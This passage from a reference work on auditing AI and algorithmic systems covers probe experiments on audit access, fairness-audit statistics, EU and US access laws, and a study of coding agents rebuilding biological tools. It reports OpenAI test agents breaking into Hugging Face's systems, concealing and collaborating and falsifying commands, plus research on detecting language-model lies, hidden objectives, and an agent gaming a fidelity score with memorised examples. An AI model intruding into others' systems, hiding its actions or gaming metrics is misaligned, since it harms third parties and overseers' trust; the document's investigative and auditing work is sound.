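Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained to carry out an audit task. They varied how much access the probe had to the audited model, how many queries it could make, and how many weights the probe had, as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer, and higher levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate values it calculates before answering. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

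| Audit task | Models audited | With the answer alone | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | Nearly as good as full access | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect answers that a developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | No better than guessing | More access |
| Detect a language model's lies | Four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights | Fairly good with many queries | The hidden layer closest to the output |

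In the first task, moderately large probes made average errors 4 to 10 percentage points smaller when they had more queries. More access improved the estimate by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor compares the share of "yes" answers among n people in each group, the standard error is at most

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n).

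That is 50 percentage points when each group has two people and 10 points when each has 50. The hidden layers add little because the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. Liu and Yang similarly found that access to the weights made little difference when they audited stroke models.

The second task imitated a dishonest developer, who received one input from the auditor but returned the model's answer to a different one. With only yes-or-no answers, the AUC stayed at about 0.5, or chance level, however many queries the probe made. Averaged over all query budgets, including very small ones, access to the model's score raised the AUC by 0.08, access to the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer by another 0.05, for an average of about 0.69 with full access. Extra queries could not make up for limited access, and more than about 100 per model brought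 little benefit. An audited party may answer auditors differently from ordinary users, so auditors also need some evidence of how the system behaves in normal use.

For lie detection, access and queries could partly replace each other.

| Average AUC for detecting lies | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

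On average, having 30 times as many conversations did not quite make up for lacking access to one hidden layer, though it did for Mistral, one of the four models. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUC. However, the probes had learned from lies that the researchers instructed the models to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average AUC with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, two models' lies became almost impossible to detect, and more access made the results slightly worse. The probes had probably learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

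These results are better evidence of which resource matters for which task than of how well a real audit would do. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs, as measured on the test data. The probes for the first two tasks also learned from more than a thousand models with known correct answers, which no real auditor has.

Access affected the outcome of a 2025 auditing game in which one group gave a language model a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which made the difference.

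### Systems close to the legal limit

Even a simple fairness audit can need a very large number of queries if the system is close to breaking the rules. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, considered a regulator that tolerates a gap of up to δ between the rates for two groups, p_a and p_b. The system breaks the rule if

|p_a − p_b| > δ.

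Their auditor queries the system about one person at a time. After each answer, it calculates

Λ = log (highest likelihood of the answers if the gap exceeds δ / highest likelihood if it does not).

The auditor finds a violation if Λ is high enough and compliance if it is low enough. If Λ is in between, the auditor keeps querying until it runs out of queries. When the true gap was close to δ, the audits often ended without a conclusion.

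Showing that a system exceeds a regulator's limit takes more data when the real gap is close to that limit. Suppose the regulator tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. If the system approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other, the real gap is 20 points. A sample of roughly 180 people per group gives a 95% margin of error of 10 points, just enough to distinguish that gap from the limit. If the system approves 41% and 30%, the gap is 11 points, so the margin must shrink to 1 point, which takes roughly 17,400 people per group.

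Access to scores as well as decisions sometimes greatly reduced the number of queries needed, but it helped little near the limit. It also changed what the audit compared, from approval rates to average scores. In a borderline case, a regulator would usually do better to demand the operator's complete decision records than to pay for more queries.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators received unusually detailed records after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then asked METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour.

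Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven agreed questions to answer. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

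The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. But they could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They therefore could not put that model back in the same situation with one detail changed, which a black-box auditor could do even without such extensive records.

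OpenAI also chose which records the researchers saw. It selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could miss agents that had communicated with the attackers but not attacked anything themselves. On the researchers' third visit, it provided a broader set: every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the main message board. To check this set, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors could use the same check whenever a company chooses what they see, provided they have an independent record to compare it with.

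About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had falsified, although all the cases the researchers found were small. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of this model had used the agents' message board. The researchers describe their AI analysts as often unreliable and expect some errors remain.

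OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important without a note in the text. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The outside analysis still ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

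Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticised OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. An invited investigator depends on the company's goodwill for this investigation and the next, so the criticism has some force even if OpenAI cooperated fully this time.

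### What European law gives outsiders

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, a tenth of the population. There are now about 25 of them, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the act has no category for large AI services.

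Article 40 of the act creates different rights for different outsiders.

| Who asks | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how the algorithms work |
| Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Non-public data for research on systemic risks in the EU |
| Other qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits | Data that is already publicly accessible on the platform |

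Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections or children. To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The regulator then orders the platform to provide access. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the order if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, so it cannot simply refuse access by citing a trade secret.

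The detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025, so it is too early to judge them by published research. Bruns describes Article 40 as helpful but imperfect. Neither the act nor its detailed rules define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering mainly aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. If X interpreted "data" this way, it might provide the number of posts that Grok labels as spam but not the prompt that defines spam for Grok.

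In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service also prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example by scraping. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a serious breach.

Large platforms must also publish a risk assessment and an independent audit every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports are so long and legalistic that Tech Policy Press built a searchable library of them for AI assistants. Outsiders can use the reports to find a platform's claims and then test them. But the platforms pay for the audits, and the published versions can leave out confidential information.

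The act does not cover welfare offices, hospitals or Uber, so it does not help with most of the other systems in this reference. For public bodies, outsiders have to rely on freedom-of-information laws, and for companies, on individuals' rights to their own data. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened those rights in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. The court held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

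A separate law, the EU's AI Act, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough to establish it. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. An alert from the act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation, so outside evidence can matter even if the people who produced it never get access to the model.

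### Reporting and audit laws in the United States

American state laws mostly require companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty because the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. The agents attacked a real company, but during a test. An Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

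New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the results, which gives outsiders some figures to check. But the law does not give independent researchers a right to query the tool or obtain its records, so a researcher who doubts a published audit may have to test the tool without the company's permission.

### Terms of service and anti-hacking law

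The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Researchers long worried that this could make it a crime to create fake accounts on a site whose terms prohibit them. Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers challenged the law because they wanted to test websites for discrimination. In 2020, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the act. The Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly in another case the following year, which makes prosecution for an ordinary sock-puppet audit less likely.

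Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close researchers' accounts, as TikTok did with the test accounts of Mosnar and colleagues. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertisements. A ban can end an audit immediately, even if the researchers would have won in court.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies commit not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research that follows rules for reporting findings. To prevent people from using research as a cover for misuse, companies could let independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

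A voluntary promise of this kind protects researchers only from the company that makes it, and only while that company keeps it. It also gives them no new access. But it would remove a serious risk for people who test public AI systems, and it would place little burden on companies that can distinguish approved researchers from attackers.

### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons not to give everyone deep access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access lets people work out a model's properties, extract its training data, train a copy or find ways around its safeguards. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without any of the company's controls. Training data and logs may also contain personal information. Rotterdam accidentally released welfare records that made a better audit possible, but the people in the records had not agreed to their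 release.

These risks depend on who gets access and what they can take away, so there are options between full publication and total secrecy. Amsterdam, for example, kept its records private by running the journalists' tests itself. Researchers have also developed cryptographic audits, in which a company proves, without revealing the model or the data, that it calculated a result correctly. Such a proof could remove the need to trust the company's calculation, but someone would still have to check that the company used the right model and data.

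Evaluators could also be placed inside the company. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who would have deep access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who would be more independent but see less. Their results suggest dividing the work by task. Outside auditors with many queries could measure gaps between groups, while embedded evaluators could look for lies and swapped answers. Embedded evaluators would need some protection from the company's influence, such as a right to publish without its approval.

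### Rebuilding biological tools from published papers

Another reason for secrecy is that some systems could help someone cause serious harm. Biological AI tools, which help scientists design and study proteins and other molecules, are useful in medicine but might also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) therefore proposes several tiers of access, with checks on users that depend on a tool's risk. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that some developers also publish only part of their methods, to limit misuse or protect the tool's commercial value.

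*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the non-profit SecureBio, tested how well this partial secrecy works. The researchers gave four AI coding agents either the full research paper about a tool or only the abstract, and asked them to build a tool that did the same job. The agents had the original training data but no internet access. The researchers measured fidelity as the rebuilt tool's score divided by the original's on one chosen metric.

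| Tool | Average fidelity, by agent and information given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest, with code that is not public | 99% to 102% | All agents matched it on this measure |
| Intermediate | 68% to 110% | The best agents matched or exceeded it |
| Most complex | Not a reliable guide | No clear reproduction |

Attempts cost between $13 and $31 on average. Having the full paper instead of the abstract raised each agent's average fidelity by only 5 to 9 percentage points for the intermediate tool, and made no useful difference for the simplest one. Withholding the rest of the paper would therefore have done little to protect these two tools from someone who already had the training data.

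A high score did not always mean an agent had rebuilt the tool. On the most complex tool, one agent scored about 100% by returning examples it already knew instead of building a working copy. Scores above 100% do not mean the copy was better overall, because the agents could concentrate on a single measure. Two of the three tools are public, and the researchers found moderate evidence that some agents remembered material about those two.

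Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers may need to be more careful about what they publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI agents could weaken rules that rely mainly on restricting access to particular tools or datasets. These concerns are reasonable, but the study did not test what happens when a developer withholds the training data, which may give better protection than withholding the method.

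Coding agents could make replicas of published methods much cheaper, but the study means less for auditors because most people who study welfare or risk scores lack the records that the agents received. Companies could also cite the results as a reason to publish less about systems that pose no biological risk. Regulators could respond by requiring companies to give vetted auditors confidential access to what they don't publish.

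### How a regulator could use a replica

A regulator can use a replica to decide whether to open an inquiry, to work out what data to request, or to support a finding that an operator has broken the law. The later uses in this list have larger consequences for the operator and need stronger proof.

| Use | What the regulator should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Prompting an inquiry | The replica uses documented information, and its result survives reasonable changes to the assumptions |
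| Framing a data request | A specific missing fact would change the conclusion |
| Supporting a finding | The replica matches the real system closely enough, for the groups and dates in question, that its errors cannot explain the result |

Regulators can open an inquiry without proof that a replica is accurate. For example, no one knew how closely the partial replica of Epic's sepsis score matched the original, but it was still a good reason to test the real score.

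Regulators need a way to screen outside reports, particularly if AI makes audits cheap. GPT-6 Astra reported problems in most of its audits of clean stroke models, and a regulator that opened an inquiry after every such report would waste most of its time. It could require each report to include the code and inputs, so that its staff can repeat the main test before contacting the operator.

For a data request, the replica can show which unknown matters. In the earlier example of two posts on X, post A was more likely to get a like and post B a reply, so their order depended on the weight of a reply. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as w, the scores are

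A = 0.10 + 0.005w and B = 0.04 + 0.01w.

Post B comes first if the weight w is greater than 12, so the regulator could ask whether w was above 12 on a particular date, and the platform could answer without revealing the exact number. More posts would create many such thresholds, but running the replica with different weights would still show which range the regulator needs to ask about. A request like this is easier to justify than a general demand for the algorithm, and harder for a platform to answer with irrelevant statistics.

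To support a finding, the regulator has to compare the replica with real decisions. Suppose the replica and the target disagree about a share e_a of one group and e_b of another. The target's flagging rate can then differ from the replica's by at most e_a in the first group and e_b in the second, so

real gap ≥ replica's gap − e_a − e_b.

If the replica shows a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups and disagrees with the target on 3% of one group and 5% of the other, the real gap is at least 12 points, which exceeds a legal limit of 10. If it disagreed on 8% of the second group instead, the real gap could be as small as 9 points, and the replica alone could not prove a violation.

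This calculation allows for the worst case, in which every error exaggerates the gap, but the regulator still has to estimate how often the reconstruction disagrees with the deployed system, using a sample of real decisions. If it checks 300 random cases in each group and finds no disagreement, it can be about 95% confident that the disagreement rate in a given group is below 1%. The sample must come from the period the finding covers. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring because of drift. Drift also means that a reconstruction that matched the system in the past would not prove that the system still breaks the rule.

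The operator should also be able to examine the replica and reply. Northpointe's reply about COMPAS, for example, exposed a mistake in how researchers had counted criminal history. A regulator that discovers such a mistake only in court could lose an otherwise sound case.

If the operator has the real model and complete records, a regulator with the power to demand them can run the decisive test directly. The plaintiffs in the case against Cnaf, for instance, can cite the agency's own study of all 2024 recipients. A replica is more useful as evidence when the operator has deleted the old model or lost the records, but then the regulator may have no real decisions to compare it with. The regulator could prevent this by ordering the operator, as soon as the inquiry opens, to keep the model and a sample of its decisions.
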